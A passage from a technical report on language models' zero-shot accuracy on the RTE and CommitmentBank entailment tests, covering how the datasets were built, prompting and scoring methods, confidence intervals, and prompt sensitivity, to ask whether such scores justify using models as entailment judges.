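# Zero-shot accuracy of language models on RTE and CommitmentBank, and what it shows about using them to judge entailment

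## The two tests, the prompting method and the argument to be examined

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise), taken as true, supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Before large language models became dominant, researchers often compared systems by their accuracy at this task. RTE and the CommitmentBank (CB) are two of the test sets they used, both small and in English. Prompted language models have scored well on them without seeing a solved example, and some people offer such scores as a reason to let models check whether a source supports an answer, a summary or a citation.

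RTE stands for "recognizing textual entailment", an older name for NLI. In *In the Mood for Inference*, Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025) use "RTE" for data sets with two labels (entailment or not) and "NLI" for those with three (entailment, contradiction, neutral), though they note that the distinction is not strict. RTE has two labels and CB has three, but this report calls both NLI.

### What counts as entailment

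RTE began as a series of competitions. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) describes the first competition and defines textual entailment. Under this definition, a premise entails a hypothesis when a person who reads the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Later competitions inherited the definition, and the *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009), from the US standards agency NIST, kept nearly the same wording. The definition has critics, but the annotators worked from it.

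It is looser than entailment in logic, where the hypothesis has to be true in every possible circumstance in which the premise is true. In one pair from the first competition, the premise mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal and six other people, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues note that he could have been badly wounded in May and died the following year, but they label the pair True because the context makes a death in 1993 much more likely.

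In other respects the rules are strict. The whole hypothesis has to follow from the premise, so one unsupported detail is enough for a negative label. Entailment also runs in only one direction. A premise that calls Time Warner the largest media and Internet company in the world does not entail that it is the largest company in the world, although someone who knows what business it is in could reasonably infer the reverse. Readers may use ordinary background knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not highly specific facts, such as Dagan and colleagues' example of the price Yahoo paid for Overture.

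### RTE

The version of RTE in common use comes from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SuperGLUE* after models had overtaken non-expert humans on its predecessor, GLUE. They merged the pairs from the first, second, third and fifth RTE competitions and reduced the labels to two, entailment and not entailment. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, describes both a two-way and a three-way version of that competition's main task. The three-way version separated hypotheses that the premise contradicts from those it leaves open, a distinction the merged set does not keep.

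The negative label can apply to a true hypothesis, as in one example from Wang and colleagues. The premise reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Many readers will remember that he did, but the label is negative because nothing in the premise supports the hypothesis.

The competitions drew their material from tasks that software already performed. The first used seven settings, including machine translation, paraphrase and reading comprehension. In the second, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues based most of the pairs on the output of real systems to make them more realistic (*The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*). The third used four settings, and *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes how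 annotators produced the pairs for each.

Information extraction systems pull facts out of news text, such as who belongs to which organisation. Annotators turned correct extractions into positive pairs and incorrect ones into negative pairs, and also wrote some pairs by hand. In one negative pair, an Italian digital rights group has asked the government to investigate Sony, and the hypothesis is that the government is investigating Sony. For information retrieval, the annotators took search queries phrased as statements, such as "robots are used to find avalanche victims", and picked passages that did or did not support them from the documents that search engines returned.

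For the question answering pairs, an annotator picked a candidate answer from a passage that a real system had retrieved, then combined the question and answer into a single statement. "How high is Mount Everest?" and "8848m" became "Mount Everest is 8848m high". The retrieved passage was the premise. For summarization, annotators mostly chose sentences that shared many words, taken from groups of news stories and their automatic summaries. To make a positive pair, they trimmed the hypothesis until the premise fully entailed it. In one negative pair, the premise describes Iran inviting the presidents of Iraq and Syria to Tehran and also mentions reports for President Bush. The hypothesis describes Bush meeting the two presidents there.

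Most premises are a sentence or two long. The third competition added longer ones, up to a paragraph, in about 17% of its test pairs.

The organisers also kept only those RTE pairs on which annotators agreed, and then removed some of those. In the first competition, two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, and one of them removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial, so about a third were excluded in total. In the third competition, three annotators judged each pair. The organisers cut 19.2% of the test pairs for disagreement, then 9.4% of the remainder because they seemed controversial, too difficult or too similar to others.

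### CB

CB comes from linguistics. In *The CommitmentBank*, de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser collected 1,200 passages to study when readers take a speaker to believe something the speaker has not asserted. Jiang and de Marneffe give an example in the title of *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* Someone who asks that question appears to believe that Florence is packed, but someone who asks it with "think" in place of "know" does not.

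Each passage ends with a sentence in which a verb such as *know*, *think* or *say* introduces a clause. That verb is negated, or it appears in a question, after a modal such as *might*, or in an *if* clause. "Jane knows that it is snowing" entails that it is snowing, but "Jane may know that it is snowing" does not, at least by logic alone, so the reader has to work out the speaker's view from the verb, the context and general plausibility. The context is up to two earlier sentences or turns of conversation. The passages come from the Wall Street Journal, British fiction and transcribed American conversations. They cover 48 verbs, but *think* accounts for 386 of the 1,200 passages.

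In *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) turned this material into an NLI test, with the passage as the premise and the clause embedded under the verb as the hypothesis. They kept only passages for which at least 80% of the ratings of the speaker's commitment fell in the same band, which left 556 items, and they used that band as the label.

One of them is a business news item reporting that General Motors has received antitrust clearance to increase a holding and that Sansui Electric has agreed to sell a 51% stake to a British company. According to analysts, however, "the accord doesn't suggest Japan is opening up to more foreign takeovers". The hypothesis is "Japan is opening up to more foreign takeovers", and the label is contradiction. Read strictly, the sentence denies only that this deal is a sign of such an opening, but the raters mostly took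 the writer to believe that no opening was under way. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in the same order, which is normal for CB because its hypotheses are clauses taken from the passages.

### Sizes and human scores

SuperGLUE divides each set into training, validation and test pairs and withholds the test labels, so work on prompting generally reports accuracy on the small number of validation pairs.

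| | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | entailment, not entailment | entailment, contradiction, neutral |
| Training pairs | about 2,500 | 250 |
| Validation pairs | 277 | 56 |
| Validation pairs per label | 146 and 131 | 23 entailment, 28 contradiction, 5 neutral |
| Accuracy from always giving the commonest label | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Human accuracy (on test pairs) | 93.6% | 98.9% |

(Wang and colleagues list 278 and 57 validation pairs, one more in each case than the sets in use. Their own scores for always giving the commonest label fit the smaller counts.)

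Because so few CB items are neutral, Wang and colleagues report a second score beside accuracy. For each label they compute F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's uses of the label that are right) with recall (the share of the items with that label that the system finds), and then they take the unweighted average of the three values. A system that answers "contradiction" every time gets 28 of 56 items right, an accuracy of 50%. Its precision on contradiction is 1/2 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2/3. Its F1 on each of the other two labels is zero, so the average is 22.2%. A system that does badly on the five neutral items can lose little accuracy, but its average F1 will fall a long way.

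The human figure for CB comes from crowdworkers, who first practised on up to 30 items with the answers available. Those who did well enough then judged a random sample of 100 test items, with five workers rating each item on a seven-point scale of certainty. Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into the three labels and took the majority vote, which matched the official label 98.9% of the time, with an F1 of 95.8%. The RTE figure of 93.6% is older. They took it from the human baseline for GLUE, and modelled their own two-step procedure on the one used there. Both figures are for the majority vote of briefly trained people, so a single reader might do worse.

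### One item from prompt to label

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To get an NLI label from it, a researcher must turn the pair into a prompt whose continuation indicates the label. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the test item but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples before the test item.

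*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) opens with the first pair in RTE's training set. The premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." The hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." The correct label is "not entailment."

First the pair needs a template, the fixed wording into which every premise and hypothesis goes. One of Webson and Pavlick's places the premise first, then the words "Should we assume that", then the hypothesis and a question mark. With the pair inserted, the model receives this:

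> No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Should we assume that weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq?

The grammar is poor because the hypothesis is a headline and the template isn't designed for headlines. The same template has to work for all 277 validation pairs.

Target words stand for the labels in the model's output. For this template, they are "yes" for entailment and "no" for not entailment. CB also needs a target word for neutral, perhaps "maybe".

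There are two common ways to get an answer from the model. Webson and Pavlick use rank classification, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the target words and takes the label of the more probable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the question mark the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "no", 0.08 to "yes" and 0.30 to "It", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. Rank classification compares only "no" and "yes", so the predicted label is "not entailment" and the item counts as correct, even though "It" was the most likely next word.

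In free generation, the model writes an answer and a person or program extracts a label from it. This is easy if the model writes "No, the first sentence reports that none have turned up." But with the invented numbers above, a model that always picks the most likely token would begin with "It" and might write "It depends on what inspectors find later." That answer is sensible but contains no target word, so the scorer needs a rule. One possible rule treats anything other than "yes" as not entailment, which marks this answer correct. Another counts any answer without a target word as an error. The same model, with the same template and item, can therefore pass under one procedure and fail under the other.

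Some papers use variants of these two methods. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) list the possible labels as lettered options and choose the letter with the lowest negative log-likelihood, that is, the most probable letter. Noble and colleagues let the model generate but block every token except E, N and C. This gives the same result as rank classification when each label is a single token and the model always outputs the most likely allowed token.

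The researcher repeats the chosen procedure for every validation pair, and the accuracy is the share of pairs whose extracted label matches the official one.

### What an entailment judge does

An entailment judge is a model used to decide whether a source supports a text, when the verdict counts as a grade or a measurement. Three made-up cases show the range of uses.

A newspaper reports that a council has postponed bridge repairs until spring, and an automatic summary of the article includes the sentence "The council has cancelled the bridge repairs." The judge receives the article as premise and the sentence as hypothesis, and should find the sentence unsupported. Checking a citation works in much the same way. A briefing claims that a drug halves the risk of relapse, but in the trial it cites, 31% of treated patients relapsed, against 40% of the others. Given the trial report as premise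 and the claim as hypothesis, the judge should again find the claim unsupported.

Grading against a reference answer takes a little more preparation. For example, the question might be when a museum reopened, with "March 2019, after four years of repairs" as the reference answer and "2019" as the answer to be graded. A person or the judge itself must first combine the question and the answer being graded into a hypothesis, "The museum reopened in 2019", to compare with the reference answer. The answer then passes. The RTE annotators combined a question and answer about Mount Everest in the same way.

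Giampiccolo and colleagues intended this resemblance. They built their question answering pairs to imitate a system that has to check whether a retrieved passage entails the answer it is about to give. They hoped that research on entailment would lead to "engines" that developers could use in many applications, as they already used syntactic parsers. Dagan and colleagues had already expressed the same hope for the first competition, and had listed evaluating machine translation among the uses, since a correct translation and a reference translation should entail each other.

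A model used to judge entailment, unlike one taking RTE, sees pairs that have no official labels, which is why a judge is needed. Its user can't check its judgments against labels and needs some other reason to trust them, and a published accuracy on RTE or CB is easy to find.

### The argument in five steps

The argument under examination runs from such an accuracy to trust in the model as a judge. People seldom write it out in full. Written out, it has five steps, and each has to hold if the accuracy is to count as a reason for trust. (A judge could be reliable even if one of them failed. Its score on RTE or CB would just not be what showed it.)

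1. The reported accuracy is a sound and stable measurement. Another researcher who tested the same model on fresh pairs of the same kind, or with a different but equally sensible template, would get about the same number.

2. Correct labels come from comparing premise with hypothesis. The model favours "no" for the Iraq pair because the premise denies what the hypothesis asserts. It would not do so just as readily without the premise, or because it leans towards "no" in general, or because the pair and its label were in its training data.

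3. The labelled relation is the one the grader needs. In RTE the label records whether a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, and in CB it records what readers think the speaker believes. A grader wants to know whether a source supports a claim, and for this step to hold that has to come to the same thing, or nearly so.

4. The skill carries over to the grader's material. Most RTE premises are a sentence or two of news or encyclopedia text. A grader may have a forty-page report as the premise and a paragraph by another language model as the hypothesis.

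5. The remaining errors leave the grades usable. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a user who wants the average quality of a thousand summaries may be able to live with that, provided the mistakes do not all lean the same way. A user who has to accept or reject a single citation is in a different position.

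## The reported accuracies and how precise they are

The zero-shot scores below date from 2020 to 2023 and come from two papers. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a Google model, and compared it with earlier models. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3.5, and compared their results with published scores for other models. The last row, included for contrast, isn't zero-shot, because Google trained that version of PaLM on labelled examples of the task.

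| Model | Year of score | Prompt policy | RTE (%) | CB (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | its developers' own prompts | 63.5 | 46.4 | Wei and colleagues |
| LaMDA-PT | 2021 | GPT-3's prompts, unchanged | 73.3 | 42.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| FLAN | 2021 | best of up to ten templates | 84.1 | 83.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| T0 | 2021 | probably an average over prompts | 80.8 | 70.1 | Qin and colleagues |
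| PaLM | 2022 | best published figure | 72.9 | 51.8 | Qin and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 2023 | best prompt found | 80.1 | 83.9 | Qin and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | June 2023 | best prompt found | 85.9 | 89.3 | Qin and colleagues |
| PaLM, fine-tuned | 2022 | trained on labelled pairs | 95.8 | 100.0 | Qin and colleagues |

GPT-3, LaMDA-PT and the zero-shot PaLM are plain language models, trained only to continue text. FLAN and T0 were trained further on many tasks written as instructions, a method Wei and colleagues call instruction tuning. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on human feedback.

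The models without instruction tuning did badly on CB, where always answering "contradiction" gets 28 of the 56 validation items right. GPT-3 got 26, LaMDA-PT 24 and PaLM 29. FLAN, which is LaMDA-PT after instruction tuning, got 47. Some of the gain may come from the prompts, because Wei and colleagues wrote up to ten templates for FLAN and picked the best, but ran LaMDA-PT on prompts that suited GPT-3.

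A model may score low zero-shot even if it can do the task. GLaM, another Google model in the same comparison, scored 33.9% on CB with no solved example in the prompt and 73.2% with one. The example probably showed the model what kind of answer to give, since one example can hardly teach a model what entailment is. Madaan and colleagues saw the same pattern on other NLI sets, where Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction tuning had poor accuracy with no examples and improved markedly with one. The early scores therefore partly measure whether the model could work out what kind of answer was expected.

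### The 2023 comparison

Qin and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could handle language tasks in general without training on any of them. Between 15 and 21 June 2023, they ran it on 20 data sets covering seven kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarization. RTE and CB were the two NLI sets.

Each prompt was an instruction followed by the test item, and the model answered in free text. The instruction named the permitted answers ("entail" or "not entail"), and both OpenAI models kept to the required format on NLI. But on a sentiment task that allowed only "positive" and "negative", the same models sometimes wrote "neutral" or "mixed". For the reasoning tasks, Qin and colleagues also tried telling the model to think step by step before answering. The NLI scores come from direct answers, so they don't measure how well a judge would do if it wrote out its reasoning first.

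ChatGPT had the best zero-shot score on both sets, which Qin and colleagues took as evidence that it is better at inferring how sentences relate. They also found that it often did worse than models trained on the specific task, as the last row of the table shows for NLI. They describe its lead over GPT-3.5 as a large margin. The lead is 16 of 277 pairs on RTE and 3 of 56 on CB.

### Why the rows are not strictly comparable

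The prompts and the way researchers chose them differ from row to row. Qin and colleagues used the best prompt they found for public models and copied the best published figure for models they couldn't run. Picking the best of several prompts raises the score even when the prompts are equally good, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose five prompts each have a true accuracy of 85%. On 56 items, each score would typically be off by about 5 points by chance, and the highest of the five would average 5 or 6 points too high if their errors were independent. The real inflation is smaller because all five prompts are tested on the same items, so their errors aren't independent. Choosing the prompt on separate items would remove the inflation.

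T0's row doesn't fit this policy. On 56 items, 39 correct answers make 69.6% and 40 make 71.4%, so no single prompt can have produced 70.1%. The RTE figure has the same problem, because 223 correct answers out of 277 make 80.5% and 224 make 80.9%. Both are probably averages over several prompts. That matters for the comparison with FLAN, which averaged only 64.1% on CB over all its templates, almost 20 points below its best one. The table puts T0 some 14 points behind FLAN on CB, but if 70.1% is an average, then on equal terms T0 was ahead. (The 95.8% for fine-tuned PaLM isn't a whole number of RTE validation pairs either. It may come from a different set of pairs, or from a slip in copying.)

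Scoring methods also differ. GPT-3's developers used rank classification. Wei and colleagues note that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which leaves less for the exact word "yes" and biases this method towards "no". They therefore ended each of FLAN's classification prompts with a list of the permitted answers. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 answered in free text.

Even "zero-shot" covers different things. Wei and colleagues kept every NLI data set out of FLAN's instruction tuning before testing it on NLI, and left out paraphrase data as well because the two tasks are similar. FLAN's tuning therefore included no NLI task at all. Qin and colleagues had no control over how OpenAI trained its models, so for ChatGPT "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contained no solved examples. (Whether the test items themselves were in the training data is a further question, which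 a later section takes up.)

Qin and colleagues report only accuracy on CB, not average F1, and ChatGPT's 50 correct answers are compatible with very different F1 scores. If its only errors were confusing three entailments with contradictions and three contradictions with entailments, its average F1 would be 92.1%. If its only errors were calling all five neutral items and one contradiction "entailment", its accuracy would still be 89.3%, but its average F1 would be 62.2%, because its F1 on neutral would be zero. GPT-3 showed a similar gap on CB's withheld test items. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, it got 75.6% of them right, but its average F1 was 52.0%.

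This gap in the evidence matters when choosing a model as a judge, because unsupported sentences in summaries are often neutral cases.

### What 56 or 277 items can show

If the validation items are a random sample from a large pool of similar items, a model's score is an estimate of its accuracy on the whole pool, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. ChatGPT answered 238 of the 277 RTE items correctly, which gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. It answered 50 of the 56 CB items correctly, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points.

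A common shortcut for a 95% interval is to go 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. This works badly when the test is small and the score is close to 100%. The Wilson interval does better. It contains every true accuracy that is compatible with the observed score, in the sense that the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error worked out from the supposed true accuracy and not from the score. With z = 1.96, its two ends are:

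> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 50 correct out of 56, or 89.3%, the interval runs from about 79% to 95%. If the true accuracy were at either end, the observed accuracy would be 1.96 standard errors away from it. The standard error on 56 items would be 2.9 points at a true accuracy of 95% and 5.5 points at 78.5%, so the interval extends further below 89.3% than above it.

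ChatGPT's CB score is compatible with an accuracy as low as 79%, which means a mistake on about one item in five, or as high as 95%, which means one in twenty. GPT-3.5's score of 47 out of 56 gives an interval from 72% to 91%, most of which overlaps with ChatGPT's. The RTE intervals are about half as wide, at 81% to 90% for ChatGPT and 75% to 84% for GPT-3.5.

For a perfect CB score of 56 out of 56, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. Resampling the items also gives zero, because every resample of a perfect record is perfect. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a paper on when AI agents commit to answers they can't know, used Wilson intervals for a result of 0 out of 40, which has the same problem. For 56 out of 56, the Wilson interval starts at 93.6%, so a perfect CB score is compatible with a true error rate of about one in sixteen.

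A few hundred more items would make the accuracies more precise, but would still leave an uncertainty of several points. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports an interval beside every accuracy, which papers on RTE and CB seldom do. Its tests have 500 items each, and one model's accuracy of 77.0% on a set of arithmetic problems has an interval from 73.1% to 80.5%, more than seven points wide.

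CB is small enough to distort averages over several tests as well. Wei and colleagues tuned a version of FLAN with only the name of the task and data set in place of full instructions, and it averaged higher than standard FLAN on five NLI sets (60.2% against 56.2%). They attribute the difference largely to CB, where this version scored 83.9% and standard FLAN averaged 64.1%, and they note that CB has only 56 examples. A difference of 19.8 points on one set out of five moves the average by 4.0 points, which is the entire gap. About eleven CB items therefore account for the gap, although the five sets together have more than 3,500 items.

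All these intervals account only for chance variation in which items the test contains, not for the choice of prompt. They also apply only to pairs like those in the test. RTE and CB both leave out pairs on which annotators disagreed, so a model's accuracy may fall outside the interval when it is used on data that includes disputed pairs.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether ChatGPT was better than GPT-3.5, because comparing them assumes that each model was tested on its own random set of items. Both were tested on the same items, so only those that exactly one model got right help show which is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only those items. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that got such an item right.

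On CB, ChatGPT made six errors and GPT-3.5 made nine. Qin and colleagues' table doesn't give the answers item by item, so we don't know how many errors the models shared. The case for ChatGPT is strongest if GPT-3.5 made the same six errors and three more. The models then differed on only three items, and ChatGPT was right on all three. This is weak evidence, because three coin tosses all come up the same one time in four. If the models had no errors in common, they differed on fifteen items, with ChatGPT right on nine and GPT-3.5 right on six. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 61% of the time. So whatever the overlap, the CB scores can't show that ChatGPT was better.

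The RTE results come closer to showing a real difference between the models. ChatGPT was right on 32 more of the entailed pairs than GPT-3.5 and 16 fewer of the others, a net lead of 16. The models must therefore have differed on at least 48 pairs. If they differed on exactly 48, the split was 32–16, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If they had no errors in common, the split was 55–39, and the chance figure rises to about 12%. Only the item-by-item answers could show whether the true figure is below the conventional 5% threshold. Any researcher who runs both models already has those answers and could publish them.

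The same reasoning applies when one model has a perfect score on CB. Every difference between the two models then favors the perfect one. Six differences in one direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and five about 6%. At the usual 5% level, then, a perfect score on CB is not significantly different from a score with five errors, which is 91% accuracy.

### The few-shot results of 2023

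*Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports higher scores for ChatGPT, 93.1% on RTE and 96.7% on CB. These scores are a poor guide to how a model performs when given only an instruction.

Sun and colleagues tried to close the gap between ChatGPT and models trained on each task. ChatGPT could then process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, far too few for a whole training set, so they looked for ways to give it as much of the labelled data as possible. They trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on the full training set, then used its internal representations to find the training pairs most similar to each test item. They put these pairs and their labels into several prompts per item, each with different examples, and chose the final answer by vote.

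Sun and colleagues then had ChatGPT write an explanation for each training example, given the correct label, and added the explanations to the prompts. After ChatGPT answered a test item, they had it check its answer in a second round. They also had it reword the item in several ways and took a vote over the answers to those versions. For tests with three labels, they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label.

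With training examples picked at random, ChatGPT scored 90.5% on RTE. Using RoBERTa to pick them raised this to 92.2%, and all the other techniques together added less than one point more. On CB, voting over several prompts raised the score from 93.8% to 95.2%, and the later steps brought it to 96.7%. (That can't be a single run on the 56 validation items either, since 54 correct answers make 96.4%.)

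RoBERTa, the system's search tool, scored 92.8% on RTE and 98.2% on CB by itself after its training. The full system, which includes ChatGPT, scored 0.3 points higher on RTE and 1.5 points lower on CB. Much of ChatGPT's apparent skill may come from labelled pairs that the same annotation projects produced and that RoBERTa chose after it had already learned the task.

People who use an entailment judge normally have no such collection. If they had a few thousand labelled pairs from their own material, they could copy the method, and these results suggest it would be worth trying. But they could also measure the judge's accuracy directly on those pairs, and would no longer need RTE or CB to justify trusting it.

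### Why there are few scores for newer models

These scores all come from older models, and developers rarely publish RTE or CB results for newer ones. Madaan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that papers announcing large language models almost never include an NLI test. They named GPT-3 as the only exception and said it had a score on just one NLI set, but both GPT-3 and PaLM have RTE and CB scores. The change in habits they described is real, though, and there is evidence for it from other kinds of test.

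In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. Once a company's models do well on a benchmark, the company tends to use it less or drop it in later releases. None of the three companies adopted a new reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning benchmark after 2023. Deveci and Ataman consider a benchmark saturated when a model reaches 80%, which ChatGPT had passed on both RTE and CB by June 2023.

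*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, calling a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. They found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, more often in the older ones. They deliberately use large standard errors. They replace the number of items with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison, and they treat models as if each had answered different items. Using the square root would raise ChatGPT's standard error on CB from 4 points to 11. These standard errors are reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how saturated they are, but they don't measure the sampling error of a single score.

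By 2026, companies were also dropping much harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It warns that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or how it wants to present the model, so a missing score doesn't prove that the model would score high.

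It would be surprising if the leading models of 2026 did worse on RTE and CB than ChatGPT did in 2023. The two validation sets together have only 333 items, so anyone who plans to use a current model as a judge can run both in an afternoon to measure how much better it does, and keep its answer to every item. But even a perfect score on CB would leave a true accuracy of 94% within the confidence interval.

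## How prompt wording changes the accuracy

A model's accuracy on RTE or CB depends on the prompt as well as on the sample of items. Researchers have found two separate faults in how models respond to prompts. Models score differently on prompts that mean the same thing, and they score well even when the prompt gives the wrong instruction.

Instability and indifference both matter to anyone who writes grading criteria. Suppose a team tells a judge to mark a sentence of a summary as supported only if the article states it or clearly implies it. If the judge is unstable, a colleague who rewrites this as "Does the article back up the sentence?" may get noticeably different grades, and the team won't know whether the summaries or the prompt got worse. If the judge is indifferent, the team can tighten the rule to "only if the article states it outright" and get the same grades as before, because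 the model applies its own standard of support instead of the team's.

Steady scores across prompts are a good sign only if the model's answers also change when the meaning of the instruction changes. A model whose answers did not depend on the instruction at all would get the same score with every prompt.

### Scores under equivalent wordings

Wei and colleagues also averaged FLAN's zero-shot scores over ten templates. On CB, the average was 64.1%, with a spread of 14.7 points (apparently a standard deviation), and the best template scored 83.9%. On RTE, the average was 78.3%, with a spread of 7.9 points, and the best template scored 84.1%.

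Chance can't explain spreads this large. If all ten templates were equally good, chance alone would spread their scores by at most about 6 points on CB and 2.5 points on RTE, and the actual spreads are two to three times as large. On CB, the nine templates that weren't chosen averaged about 62%.

Wei and colleagues treat the average as an estimate of what a typical instruction would achieve. Someone who writes one sensible prompt and has no labelled pairs to test it on can therefore expect about 64% from FLAN on CB. The 84% figure applies to someone who can try ten prompts and check them on labelled pairs. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the CB average to 82.6% and reduced the spread to 4.4 points, but made little difference on RTE (79.9%, with a spread of 6.9 points).

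FLAN's templates differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which differences matter. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) varied one property at a time. They wrote 550 prompts for six data sets, including RTE and CB, in versions that differed only in grammatical mood, voice, tense, modal verb or choice of synonym. For example, they changed "Do you find this movie review positive?" to "Did you find", "Might you find" and "Tell me if you find".

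They ran the prompts zero-shot on five models: LLaMA 30b, two sizes of Meta's OPT, and OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned version of OPT, in the same two sizes. They scored by rank classification with "yes", "no" and, for CB, "maybe" as target words. They used 500 items per data set, so the CB scores don't come from the usual 56 pairs alone. These are the results for the synonyms in the three largest models, with a prompt that has no instruction in the last row:

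| Noun in the prompt | LLaMA 30b, CB (%) | OPT 30b, CB (%) | OPT-IML 30b, CB (%) | OPT-IML 30b, RTE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assertion | 52.0 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| claim | 49.6 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| entailment | 42.4 | 46.0 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| implication | 54.4 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 69.9 |
| no instruction | 55.2 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 41.2 |

OPT 30b scored 67.8% on CB when the prompt used "assertion" and 46.0% when it used "entailment", the technical term for the relation it had to detect. The noun alone probably doesn't explain this 22-point gap. Leidinger and colleagues treat "assertion" and "claim" as one pair of synonyms and "entailment" and "implication" as another, so the sentences around the two pairs may differ as well. A cleaner comparison is within one pair, where replacing "entailment" with "implication" raised LLaMA's score by 12 points.

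Instruction tuning helped, but accuracy still varied with the wording of the prompt. OPT-IML 30b averaged between 68.6% and 80.1% on CommitmentBank, depending on the grammatical category of the prompts. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was less accurate, but its averages varied by only 5 points.

Leidinger and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which prompt wording would work. They tested whether models do better with prompts that are short, use common or unambiguous words, or have low perplexity (meaning that the text is predictable to the model). None of these patterns held across models and data sets. On CB, less predictable prompts went with higher accuracy for LLaMA and lower accuracy for OPT 30b. Good prompts also transferred poorly between models. Using one model's best prompt on another often lowered accuracy on CB by 5 points or more.

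### How a template can tilt the answers

Accuracy varies with prompt wording partly because rank classification compares the probabilities of the target words, which depend on more than the premise and hypothesis. Leidinger and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues observed in 2021 that models favour answer words that appear often in the prompt or near its end, or that were common in the training text. Each template therefore has its own bias towards "yes" or "no".

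Zhao and colleagues proposed using a content-free input to measure the model's lean toward one answer, then correcting for that lean. The simplified example below uses invented numbers for the pair about weapons in Iraq, whose correct label is "not entailment". Each probability is one target word's share of the two words' combined probability.

| | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The Iraq pair in the template | 0.60 | 0.40 |
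| "N/A" in place of both texts | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First row divided by second row | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Without the correction, the model wrongly answers "yes". The template gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 even when there is nothing to judge, and the Iraq pair lowers it to 0.60. The correction counts that drop as evidence for "no", in effect raising the threshold for answering "yes" from 0.50 to 0.75.

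A lean like this can greatly lower the accuracy of a model that tells the pairs apart perfectly. Suppose that, with this template, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for every entailed RTE pair and 0.60 for every other pair. Rank classification then labels every pair as entailment and scores 52.7%, but a threshold of 0.75 for "yes" would give 100% accuracy with the same probabilities. On CB, always answering "no" scores 50%, always answering "yes" scores 41%, and always answering "maybe" scores 9%, so a template that only changes the preferred answer can move the score by about 40 points.

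The "N/A" input used for the correction isn't perfectly neutral, because a text arguably entails an exact copy of itself, which would make "yes" the right answer. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often provide only in part. It removes only a constant bias toward one answer, so if a wording makes the model worse at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, changing the threshold won't fix that.

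A lean explains how a template can change the answer, but not why prompts with the same meaning have such different effects inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at the internal vectors that a model computes for a prompt, layer by layer, before it predicts the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be these vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and let g be the gradient, which measures how fast the log probability of the correct answer changes as the vector moves away from h₀. For small differences, approximately:

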